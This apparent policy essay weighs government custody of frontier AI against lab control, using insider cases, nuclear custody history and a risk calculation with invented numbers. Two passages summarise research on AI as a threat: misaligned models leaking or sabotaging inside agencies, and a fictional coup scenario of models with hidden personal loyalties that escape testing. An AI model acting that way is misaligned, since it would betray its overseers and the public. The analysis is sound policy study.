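Jack Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard as a teenager and maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He had a Top Secret clearance because the networks carried secret material, although his job didn't require him to read it. From 2022 he shared classified information with friends on Discord, a chat service, apparently to impress them. He first typed out what he had read and later posted photographs of the documents, which included assessments of the war in Ukraine and of weaknesses in Ukrainian air defences. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

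The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* describes the inspector general's review of the whole unit, which was separate from the criminal case. Colleagues had seen Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and looking at material unrelated to his work. Supervisors told him to stop, but he kept his access. A few people knew enough to alert security officials but deliberately held back details, partly because they feared the officials would overreact.

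MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023) reports that those disciplined ranked as high as colonel. The commander of the intelligence wing lost his post, and the Air Force gave the group's mission to other units.

The fear of overreaction matters for AI labs because colleagues are likely to notice odd behaviour before vetting detects it. If a friend could lose his clearance, and therefore any job in the field, because of a report, people may speak to him privately instead. Harsher rules could therefore lead to fewer reports. A lab might learn more if it could respond to a minor concern with a limited measure, such as closing access to one set of files.

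### The anthrax letters

In these cases someone took information or tools out, and other people carried out any attack that followed. The anthrax letters of 2001 are the nearest precedent for an insider who uses a dangerous capability himself. In September and October of that year, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and several media organisations. The spores killed five people and made 17 others ill.

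The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. A laboratory record in *The Anthrax Files* (Rockwood, 2011) confirms that he was also the custodian of a flask labelled RMR-1029. By 2007, genetic tests had led investigators to believe that the spores in the letters descended from those in the flask. They then used interviews, polygraphs, alibis and laboratory records to rule out the other people with access to it.

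Other evidence pointed to Ivins. He had spent unusual hours in the laboratory shortly before each mailing, and investigators thought he wanted to rescue a vaccine programme that was heading for failure. But he killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but didn't prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere. If the spores did come from the flask, someone had grown a new batch from its contents at least once. The committee also found no sound basis for estimating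 how much skill the work had taken or how long, with possible times ranging from a few days to several months. It took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

These doubts are more about who sent the letters than about whether the sender was an insider. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the Army laboratory had shared with other laboratories around the world, so the sender probably had access to a laboratory somewhere. That isn't certain either, and the committee wanted further study of inconsistent traces of the strain from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax.

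If the Justice Department is right about Ivins, he got his weapon from a government laboratory set up to defend against biological weapons, where the controls relied on trusting him even though he could work alone with it at night. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his long history of mental illness would have disqualified him if anyone had properly reviewed his records. Counting the stock would not have exposed him either, because a person can grow a new batch of spores from a tiny sample and leave the original in place, much as a person can copy model weights.

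Investigators spent seven years looking for the source of the attacks and considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. For part of that time they concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory. They eventually cleared him, and the government paid him about $5.8 million. The attacks also prompted a large expansion of American biodefence research, which gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens. A government frightened by the misuse of an AI model might likewise start projects that create more insiders.

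A lab that logged every use of its models could investigate much faster than the FBI did, provided that the suspect couldn't edit the logs. The FBI had a similar problem with independence, because early in the case it relied on Ivins for expert help with the anthrax.

### Further cases from 2025 and 2026

Insiders at security agencies continued to appear in court. In January 2025 the CIA analyst Asif Rahman pleaded guilty over top-secret documents that had appeared on social media the previous October and described Israeli preparations to attack Iran (MCAC, *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*). In July 2025 a civilian Air Force employee at Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, admitted sharing secrets with someone on a foreign dating site (Department of Justice, *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty*). In November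 2026 an Army sergeant, Jian Zhao, admitted his part in a conspiracy to sell military secrets to China (Seck, 2026, *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China*).

The latest arrest at an intelligence agency came on 23 October 2026. In *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses Ian Brinksman, a software developer who worked for the CIA through a contractor, of looking up secrets far outside his duties and giving them to a romantic partner who published an online newsletter. The CIA referred the case to the FBI, so its own security staff may have noticed him, but only after some of the information had allegedly leaked. Brinksman has not been convicted.

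Several of these people were discovered within months, much faster than Ames or Hanssen. Agencies now record more of what people do on their computers, which has probably helped. The people who post secrets online or write to strangers are also the easiest to find. A careful spy who began in 2025 might not appear in any court record until the 2040s.

### Leaks to the press and sales to foreign states

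Prosecutors can use the same espionage law against someone who leaks secrets to a newspaper and someone who sells them to Russia. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) lists Brinksman's case as a leak to the press, while the Justice Department calls it a betrayal of his oath. Both descriptions could be accurate. But a study of how well custody protects dangerous systems shouldn't treat every leak as the same kind of failure, because some reveal that the custodian is breaking the law.

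Snowden's case is difficult to judge. His documents revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of nearly all Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised this, and Congress ended the programme that year. He could have exposed the programme with a few dozen documents, but the House Intelligence Committee found that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

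Leaving Snowden out would not improve the government's record much. None of the other eight people in the table was mainly trying to expose government wrongdoing. Ames, Hanssen and Williams wanted money, although Hanssen seems to have enjoyed the deception as well. Fuchs and Hall acted from political conviction. Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge, Martin seems to have been a hoarder, and Teixeira wanted attention from his friends. Vetting that looks for debts and foreign relatives would have revealed little about most of them.

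The distinction between whistleblowing and theft is easier to apply to AI, because someone who wants to warn the public that a model is dangerous may need a test result or an email but rarely needs the weights. An agency that restricts access to both the weights and such documents will stop some thieves and some whistleblowers, and both effects will reduce its recorded breaches.

### Why nobody can compare the breach rates

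Known spies are extremely rare among people with security clearances. A Pentagon research centre studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related crimes between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. With roughly three million people cleared at any one time, that is about one known case per million people per year. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would average one known case every 200 years.

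Labs should not rely on that figure, which is an average over millions of clearance holders. Most of them never handle anything a foreign government would pay much for, while a large share of a frontier lab's technical staff do. Foreign services choose their targets, so the average is a poor guide to the risk to a few hundred people who can copy a leading model.

The figure also leaves out insiders who were never caught. A fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, more than 70 years after he worked there. The CIA task force admitted that if Schulte had quietly given the tools to a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of most data on the agency's specialised systems.

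Private labs publish even less than agencies do about insider breaches. Much is known about the agencies' failures because inspectors general, congressional committees and criminal trials expose them. A lab that discovers a theft may dismiss the employee quietly, because a trial would alarm investors and reveal what the thief took. Trenchant has published nothing comparable to the CIA's report. Outsiders learn about insiders at the AI labs mostly from a few prosecutions, such as that of the former Google engineer, and from anonymous staff like those who spoke to Reuters about OpenAI.

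Counts of publicly known thefts can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency and a lab each suffer ten thefts in a decade. The agency discovers six and prosecutes four in open court, while the lab discovers four and reports one. The public would see four thefts at the agency and one at the lab, and might conclude that the lab was four times safer, even though both had the same number of thefts and the lab detected fewer of them.

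Deterrence might favour the government, but it is just as hard to measure. Williams was charged only with stealing trade secrets. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that his lawyer told the court prosecutors would have brought "different, more serious, charges" if they had thought he knew the tools would reach Putin's government. Classifying model weights would make heavy charges easier to bring, which might deter some people who would steal from a company. The threat of charges did not deter Williams, who delivered stolen code days before an interview with the FBI.

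Government custody can't be counted on to remove the insider risk, because agencies with all the protections it would provide have repeatedly lost what they were guarding. Their losses don't prove that the labs would do better, though. The government may well be safer than a lab where any employee can copy the weights unnoticed, but less safe than one that requires two people for every export and has outsiders check its logs. Congress could make the comparison fairer by requiring labs and agencies to report insider incidents, confidentially and in the same form, to a body that runs neither.

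## Who could misuse the system after control moves to government

Most of the insiders caught at security agencies had taken something out of the building. If a government held a frontier AI system, some of its people could also misuse the system where it stood, with every lock and guard in place. Critics of custody build their main objection on this, which can be called the relocation argument:

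1. An AI system is useful only if some people can run it, change it and decide what it is for.
2. Anyone who can do these things could misuse the system.
3. Custody changes who these people are, but somebody still has to do the jobs.
4. So custody can't abolish the insider risk. It can only make it larger or smaller.

The argument is hard to dispute, but it establishes only that a lab's insider problem does not end once soldiers guard the data centre. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on how many people get access, how likely each is to misuse it, what each can do alone, and how much harm they would do.

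### The new insiders

| Position | Possible misuse | Who might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Using the system against opponents or to stay in office | Courts, Congress, and staff who refuse |
| Agency head | Going beyond what the law or the president allows, and hiding it | The president, an inspector general |
| Military commander | Turning AI-run weapons or hacking tools on the government | Other commanders, civilian leaders |
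| Cleared operator | Running private searches, copying the weights | Supervisors, anyone who reads the access logs |
| Contractor | The same, plus sabotage during maintenance | The agency and the contractor's own employer |

Of the people who could misuse the system under government control, the head of state differs most from anyone at a lab. A lab's chief executive who wanted to jail a critic would have to persuade the police and a court. An American president commands the armed forces and chooses the people who run the agencies and the Justice Department, so several of the people who might stop a president are the president's own appointees.

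A government that relies on AI may also face an insider threat from the AI itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, points out that models in agencies already have access to classified information and secure networks. A model with goals its makers didn't intend could leak, steal or sabotage much as an employee could. The memorandum recommends adapting the continuous monitoring that agencies use on cleared staff to AI models. This danger exists at a lab too, but a model inside an agency would be closer to weapons and secrets.

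### A calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50 people at a lab could each misuse its best system, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one misuse that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Now suppose a government project would have 200 such people, because it needs guards, auditors, commanders and contractors as well as engineers, and that vetting halves each person's chance of misusing the system to 0.05% a year. The chance of at least one misuse rises to 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

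| Arrangement | Chance of misuse in one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps control | 4.9% | 39% |
| Custody fully transfers to the government | 9.5% | 63% |
| Either group can act alone | 13.9% | 78% |
| Both groups must agree, and are independent | 0.5% | 5% |

In this example, government custody doubles the risk even though the vetting works, because four times as many people have access. The risk would equal the lab's if the government could run the project with 100 people, and would be lower with fewer. The risk is highest if the government takes a copy and the lab keeps its own.

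The 0.5% is the product of 4.9% and 9.5%, and multiplying them is valid only if the two groups are independent. They are not independent if the same person appoints both, if members of both are loyal to the same leader, or if both must obey the same orders. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone with authority over both groups orders a misuse and everyone complies, the total risk rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and such orders account for about two-thirds of it. Requiring the consent of more groups would not bring the risk below 1% if they also obeyed that person.

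Independent groups might do even better than the table suggests, because a willing engineer and a willing official would still have to find each other and want the same thing.

The table also gives every misuse equal weight. If the average misuse by an official did half as much harm as the average misuse at a lab, expected harm would be the same under full custody and lab control. That could happen if officials mostly ran searches out of curiosity while lab insiders sold weights to foreign states. But one president who used the system to cancel an election could do more harm than decades of such searches.

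### How AI could help a small group take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about that extreme case. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The three researchers think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Heads of state and military officials already work for the government, and under full custody project leaders would too. The paper identifies three things that would make a coup easier.

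**Loyalty to institutional leaders.** AI could replace the people who might refuse a head of state's orders, just as it could replace a chief executive's staff. Forethought gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. AI systems in their place might have obeyed. In a state project, the head of state would have a respectable reason, as commander-in-chief, to ask for obedience. The coup paper describes a hypothetical case in which engineers hurriedly train military robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. In this scenario, no one has to be planning a coup when the robots enter service.

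A model with a secret loyalty could appear to serve its institution while working for one person. The researchers consider a company executive most likely to create one, because an executive could have AI systems do the tampering and have each generation of models pass the loyalty on to the next. The director of a state project would have the same opportunity. In their scenario, the United States launches "Project Prometheus" in 2030 under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his human staff with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with his work, so he hides a loyalty to himself in every later system. Tests miss it because no outside organisation has AI capable of detecting it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House.

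If only a few people can use a system that is far better than any other at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, nobody else has a comparable system to defend themselves with. A company has to justify keeping its best model from customers, but a classified project would restrict access by default. Senior officials could also demand unmonitored access on national security grounds, and people outside the project might not know what the system can do.

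Reeves is a government appointee and his victim is the president, so even a president who trusts himself completely has a reason to worry about custody. The story is fictional, however. Researchers have built models with hidden goals as demonstrations, but these fall far short of a loyalty that survives several generations of models and military testing. All three dangers also depend on AI much more capable than any that existed when the paper came out.

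Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the loyalties of military and government AI systems to get significant scrutiny, whereas they think a chief executive may find it easy to demand personal loyalty from a private company's AI. Government custody could therefore reduce the risk from a chief executive, provided that the scrutiny continued once the work became secret. Overall, they still advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

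### One project or several

A government could take custody of several labs' models and keep the labs separate. Many plans would merge them, though, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would follow. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.)

Rival labs have the expertise to notice when a competitor's model is doing something strange, and a commercial reason to say so. Merging the labs into one project would remove this scrutiny. It would also remove the pressure to sell good models widely, so everyone outside the project would have weaker AI. A single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of five labs could, because there is only one president. The project's rules could include checks, but its leaders could drop a rule more easily than a company can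 ignore its competitors.

The best argument for merging the labs into one project is security. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, and the government could give it protection that it might not be able to give several. But a single project would also be a more tempting target. Forethought concludes that merging would probably keep the weights from weaker thieves, but that its effect on theft by China, which would try harder, is unclear. Supporters of one project also argue that every extra lab adds people who can leak. That is true if merging reduces the total number of staff, but a national project might well keep them all and hire more.

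Forethought's best guess is that merging AI labs into a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It calls this very uncertain and adds: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." It would change its mind if only a single project could be made secure enough, if regulation couldn't stop several labs from racing, or if someone designed convincing protection against a coup.

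The security question seems the most important of these. If several labs can't keep their weights from criminals and hostile states, the case against merging is much weaker, since a stolen system has no checks on it. But nobody has shown that the government couldn't protect several sites, and it already guards more than one nuclear weapons laboratory.

An international project would have keyholders who don't answer to the same president. Forethought explored that idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but says in the introduction that it doesn't currently plan to take the work further.

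### Who chose the users in 2026

In 2026, the US government took over from companies the decision about who could use new frontier models, without taking custody of the models themselves. In April, Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos. On 26 June, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By mid-July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration was dictating who got the newest models, but a White House official told the network that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

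The companies still held the weights and could turn a customer away, so a dangerous customer now had to get past both a company and the government. This resembles the arrangement in the safest row of the table. But either one could also block a customer by itself, so officials could now favour friends and punish critics. The companies and the government also weren't very independent of each other, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials can use model reviews and export controls both for safety and to discipline companies that don't comply.

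Outsiders could not easily tell which was happening. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the testing framework it finalised in August. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme for early access but confused about how it worked. AEI, a conservative think tank, said companies depended on "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power".

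The administration also sought to limit a foreign check. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute could. The British testers are valuable partly because no American president appoints them, though an American review may also be reasonable.

Restricted access may not last long enough to give anyone decisive power. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. A lead that short is reassuring when the concern is a hacking tool, but it would be less reassuring if AI began improving itself quickly, because a few months could then give its holder an enormous advantage.

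### NSA employees who spied on their partners

The NSA's surveillance systems provide a rare record of how government operators misuse a powerful tool. In September 2013, NSA inspector general George Ellard answered a question from Senator Chuck Grassley about deliberate misuse of these systems. His letter (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2013) lists 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. At least eight involved a spouse, a lover or a former partner.

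One employee listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years, until a woman he was sleeping with became suspicious and told a colleague. Another monitored a number she had found in her husband's phone and ended up recording him. A member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise.

Audits of the search logs caught four of the 12 cases, including the one involving the ex-girlfriend's emails, which auditors found within four days. Five others came to light through polygraphs or employees' own admissions, in one case seven years after the event. Some people evidently confess when they expect to take a polygraph, even though the test may be poor at identifying spies. A technical limit also partly stopped one man who searched for his own home number and his foreign girlfriend's number.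 The system blocked the search for his home number because it was American, but allowed the other.

The punishments were light. Seven of the nine civilians retired or resigned before the agency punished them, while all three members of the military lost rank or access. AP's *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) slightly overstated this when it reported that workers could retire before being punished in nearly every case. The agency referred at least six cases to the Justice Department, and CNN's *NSA: Some used spying power to snoop on lovers* found no sign of charges in any of them.

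About one known case a year is few for an agency with tens of thousands of employees. Reports the agency released in December 2014, after a request from the American Civil Liberties Union, also seemed to describe human error more often than malice, according to The Intercept (2014). But so many of the 12 cases came to light through a confession or a suspicious girlfriend that there were probably others. The record supports custody in one respect, because the logs worked when someone read them, but a lab could keep the same logs.

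### COINTELPRO

The NSA employees broke their agency's rules, whereas the FBI's headquarters approved the misuse in COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s under Senator Frank Church, reported in *COINTELPRO* (1976) that headquarters authorised 2,370 secret actions against people and groups inside the United States between 1956 and 1971.

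The FBI first targeted the Communist Party, then added the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, black organisations and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers. An FBI section chief told investigators, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure," when they asked whether nobody had died from such a label because of luck or planning.

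The FBI targeted Martin Luther King Jr. from late 1963 until his death in 1968. It bugged his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that the bureau wanted to destroy him partly because he might abandon non-violence.

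The FBI's COINTELPRO program had a form of two-person control in which field offices proposed actions and supervisors at headquarters reviewed them. One supervisor said that before recommending a letter to someone's spouse, he considered whether a break-up would disrupt the movement enough to be worth it. The approvals did little to protect the targets because everyone involved worked for the same director, J. Edgar Hoover, and had the same aim. The man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was legal.

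Officials outside the FBI did no better. The bureau had at least hinted at its actions against communists and white supremacists to several attorneys general, some members of Congress and, in 1958, the Cabinet. The record doesn't show that any of them asked for details. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another that he couldn't have stopped it. Hoover ended the programme in 1971 because he feared exposure after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers.

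Presidents used the agencies for politics too. Franklin Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy, and Lyndon Johnson asked it to check the staff of his election opponent, Barry Goldwater. But an agency could act without the president. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and the CIA told Richard Nixon, falsely, that the illegal opening of mail had stopped, and proposed resuming it. Nixon agreed but changed his mind five days later, and the CIA went on opening letters anyway.

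Since COINTELPRO, Congress has created intelligence committees, a surveillance court and more inspectors general. They would make a similar campaign harder to run and easier to discover, though the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001 continued for years despite them. The FBI also needed large numbers of agents and informants for COINTELPRO, but with capable AI, a few officials could read everyone's messages and write the anonymous letters themselves.

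### Why officials may still be the better custodians

Defenders of custody can accept all this and still prefer the government. Voters can remove a president, the Constitution limits presidents to two elected terms, and Congress can question officials, cut their budgets and impeach them. Nobody outside a company votes for its chief executive, and at Meta even the other shareholders can't remove Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the votes.

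The law also places stricter limits on officials than on companies. The First and Fourth Amendments restrain the government but mostly don't apply to private companies. An agency that uses a model to track critics may violate the Constitution, while a company that quietly tilts its model's answers towards its owner's politics may break no law. Agencies also have to keep records, and they disclose more than labs do, which is partly why the list of official abuses, like the list of breaches, is long. The public knows about the NSA's 12 cases because an inspector general answered a senator's inquiry.

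Another argument is democratic, since nobody elected AI companies to make decisions about public danger. Ackerman objects that Anthropic wants regulators to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The example is weaker than he suggests, because California's legislature put almost the same number in its own AI law, but a legislature is the right body to choose that number.

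This reply is strong against a chief executive with a weak board, but officials are also hard to stop in practice. Elections didn't end COINTELPRO, which ran under four presidents from two parties. Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years without standing for election. People can't sue over what an agency has done to them if they don't know about it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, which no company chief executive has.

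Company leaders may answer to fewer people than government officials do, but while a company holds the system, the FBI can investigate and arrest its executives, and prosecutors can charge them. After control moves to the government, those investigators and prosecutors work for the same government that holds the system.

### When custody would make misuse less likely

Custody would probably reduce misuse if the lab's access really ended and fewer people could act alone afterwards. The logs would also have to go to someone who could act on them and didn't owe their job to the president. The case for custody is stronger still if the main fear is theft, or a chief executive the board can't restrain.

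Published rules would help outsiders notice when officials abused their power. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which states publicly when regulators may demand information and evaluate a model. Officials can misuse a published power too, but a company or a journalist can compare the officials' actions with what the law allows.

The critics are right if the government adds its own copy while the lab keeps the original, or if every keyholder answers to one person. They are also right if secrecy keeps courts and Congress from learning about misuse until it is too late to reverse it. The answer could change as AI improves, even if the law stays the same. A president who no longer needed engineers, operators and officers to cooperate in misusing the system could do a great deal of harm before the next election.

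## Civilian custody of nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1967

From 1947, a civilian agency held the United States' nuclear bombs and the armed forces held the aircraft that could drop them, so neither could use the bombs without the other. This was the fullest American attempt to divide control of a decisive technology within the government. The division was complete for about four years, and presidents dismantled it over the next 16.

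### The fight over military control

In the autumn of 1945, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board of a new atomic agency and manage its daily operations. President Truman urged Congress to pass it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. But it stalled in the Senate because some provisions seemed to give the military a hidden way to influence the agency. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb also opposed the bill, and Truman later turned against it.

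Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act put five civilians in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission and made the commission responsible for developing, making and holding nuclear weapons. It also made nuclear information secret from the moment it was created. The armed forces could advise the commission and follow its work through a liaison committee. Nine senators and nine representatives formed a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the programme.

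One clause of the act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. He did not need the consent of Congress or the commission. The act therefore restrained the generals but not the president, who could end civilian custody by signing a letter.

The commission took over the stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. The Pentagon's official account, *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Atomic Energy, 1978), says Truman was shocked to learn the following April how small the stockpile was. It held about 13 weapons, none of them assembled.

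### How the commission held the bombs

Early nuclear bombs had a removable core of plutonium or uranium, and the rest of the bomb couldn't produce a nuclear explosion without it. The commission kept the cores and the other parts at a few guarded sites. (A bomber crew without a core had no nuclear weapon, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights has a working system even if the original never leaves the vault.)

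Using a bomb took several steps:

1. The president directed the commission to hand over weapons.
2. The commission and the Pentagon each notified their field offices, which notified the storage sites.
3. The commission's custodian at the site released the weapons to the military.
4. A military team assembled them and loaded them onto aircraft.

Military personnel heavily outnumbered the civilians. Around 1950, Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, including about 200 guards. Soldiers and airmen did most of the inspection and maintenance under the commission's supervision, because the commission didn't have enough staff. The civilians could not have fought off the garrison, but an officer who wanted to use a bomb without permission would have had to take it from them openly, with the garrison's help.

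In 1948 the handover of bombs to the military added little delay, because the rest of the preparation for an attack was so slow. Wainstein's 1975 study for the Pentagon, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, reports that only two teams were available to assemble bombs, and each was expected to take 24 to 36 hours per bomb. The head of Strategic Air Command, which flew the long-range bombers, thought it could take up to five days to get the first loaded aircraft off the ground.

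### Truman's refusal in July 1948

The armed forces asked for custody of the atomic bombs almost from the start. Their best opportunity came in the summer of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and Truman sent bombers to Europe, though the bombs stayed in the United States.

On 21 July James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, put the military's case to the president. He argued that a surprise attack would be the worst time to move weapons from one organisation to another. He also thought that the crews who might have to drop the bomb should know its defects and trust it, and that the services could store it closer to where they would need it.

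David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was not just another weapon, because using it would have enormous political consequences. He also argued that the scientists who were still improving it could look after it more efficiently. In June, he had already conceded to Forrestal that the commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

A few days before the meeting, Truman had told Forrestal that he did not want to have "some dashing lieutenant-colonel decide when would be the proper time to ...". Two days after the meeting, he turned down the military's request for custody. His formal reasons included public policy, the link between custody and research, and the state of the world. Privately, he told Forrestal that the coming election had influenced him and that they could revisit the question afterwards.

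Truman also had reason to distrust the services, which were fighting one another for money and missions. In May he had reprimanded each of the joint chiefs in writing for ignoring his instructions. His budget director told Lilienthal that handing atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Truman did not change his mind after the election, and in April 1949 he told the commission's scientific advisers that the matter would stay decided as long as he had anything to do with it.

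### From nine bombs to the whole stockpile

Soon after the Korean War began in June 1950, the military asked to store bombs without their cores at bases abroad, and Truman agreed. By the end of July, 89 sets of these parts were in Britain, and the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* received 15 more in August. The cores stayed in the United States under the commission, ready to follow by fast aircraft. For bombs meant for use from Britain, the cores and the other parts had different owners and were kept on different continents until at least April 1954, when the military got authority to keep complete weapons there.

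Truman broke the rule of civilian custody on 6 April 1951, when he transferred nine complete weapons to the Air Force. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard that a request was under consideration and called the White House, where he learned that the president had already decided. According to Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, Truman told him that Chinese and Soviet forces were massing near Korea and might drive the Americans out. Truman assigned the nine bombs personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, and they went to Guam in June.

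Truman never let the military have more than those nine. President Eisenhower transferred thousands. The Pentagon's custody history is heavily redacted, but, as Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, point out, some of the missing custody figures appear in Wainstein's study. They give the number of weapons at the end of each fiscal year, in June:

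| Year | Commission | Military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1950 | about 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

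Eisenhower approved his first transfer to the military in June 1953, for Guam and for ships at sea. In August 1955 he tried to keep weapons with yields above 600 kilotons, about 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, in the commission's custody even when they sat on military bases. The commission had to station its own custodians with these weapons, and nobody could insert a core unless a custodian approved and was present, except in an emergency transfer.

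Civilian custody was difficult at sea, where the Pentagon complained that even a disguised civilian aboard a warship would reveal to an enemy that it carried nuclear weapons. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission began appointing commanding officers as its custodians, so a captain whose ship might use the bomb also held it on the commission's behalf. The records still listed the weapons as being in civilian custody, but no second person aboard had to agree to their release.

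Eisenhower gave up the distinction in February 1959 and transferred custody of every weapon stored with the forces. The official history seems to put the military's share at 82% at that point, well above Wainstein's figure for June, but the two figures may measure different things. When Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90% of more than 18,000 weapons.

The commission could not veto a transfer, but its remaining custody of the stockpile let it delay one. It did so again in February 1961, when its acting chairman told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it would put off carrying out Eisenhower's last transfer order so that Kennedy could review it. The joint chiefs protested. In May, Kennedy approved most of the plan but held back further weapons meant for allied forces.

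By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission was due to keep only about 1,800 weapons, or 6% of the stockpile, at sites that the military ran. The argument over custody had begun with the constitutional place of the armed forces, but the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing these weapons to the military as a small economy measure. It would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson gave the order in February 1967.

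### Why the division eroded

The main reason was time. The handover hardly mattered when a bomb took a day to assemble, but it became a serious obstacle once the Soviet Union could attack with little warning. In 1953 the commission estimated that its order would reach the storage sites 12 minutes after the president acted. The Pentagon replied that this assumed ideal conditions, and a practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays. By 1960 some allied aircraft in Europe were on 15-minute alert with American bombs attached.

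Changes in weapon design also made civilian custody harder to maintain. Early bombs had removable cores, which let Truman give the military the rest of a bomb without giving it a usable weapon. This made divided custody enforceable, but it also let the military gain custody in small steps, each easier to approve than a transfer of whole weapons. In later "sealed-pit" weapons, the nuclear material was built in, so a custodian could no longer store it separately. Once a warhead was mounted on a missile in a silo or submarine, a civilian custodian had very little to do.

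The joint chiefs or the defence secretary pressed for wider military custody in 1948, 1951, 1952, 1953, 1956 and 1958, and each concession made the remaining restrictions look more arbitrary. The Atomic Energy Commission had also come to depend on military labour. In March 1951, its chairman called its custody an empty concept because the services were already doing so much of the work.

### The Joint Committee's power and its end

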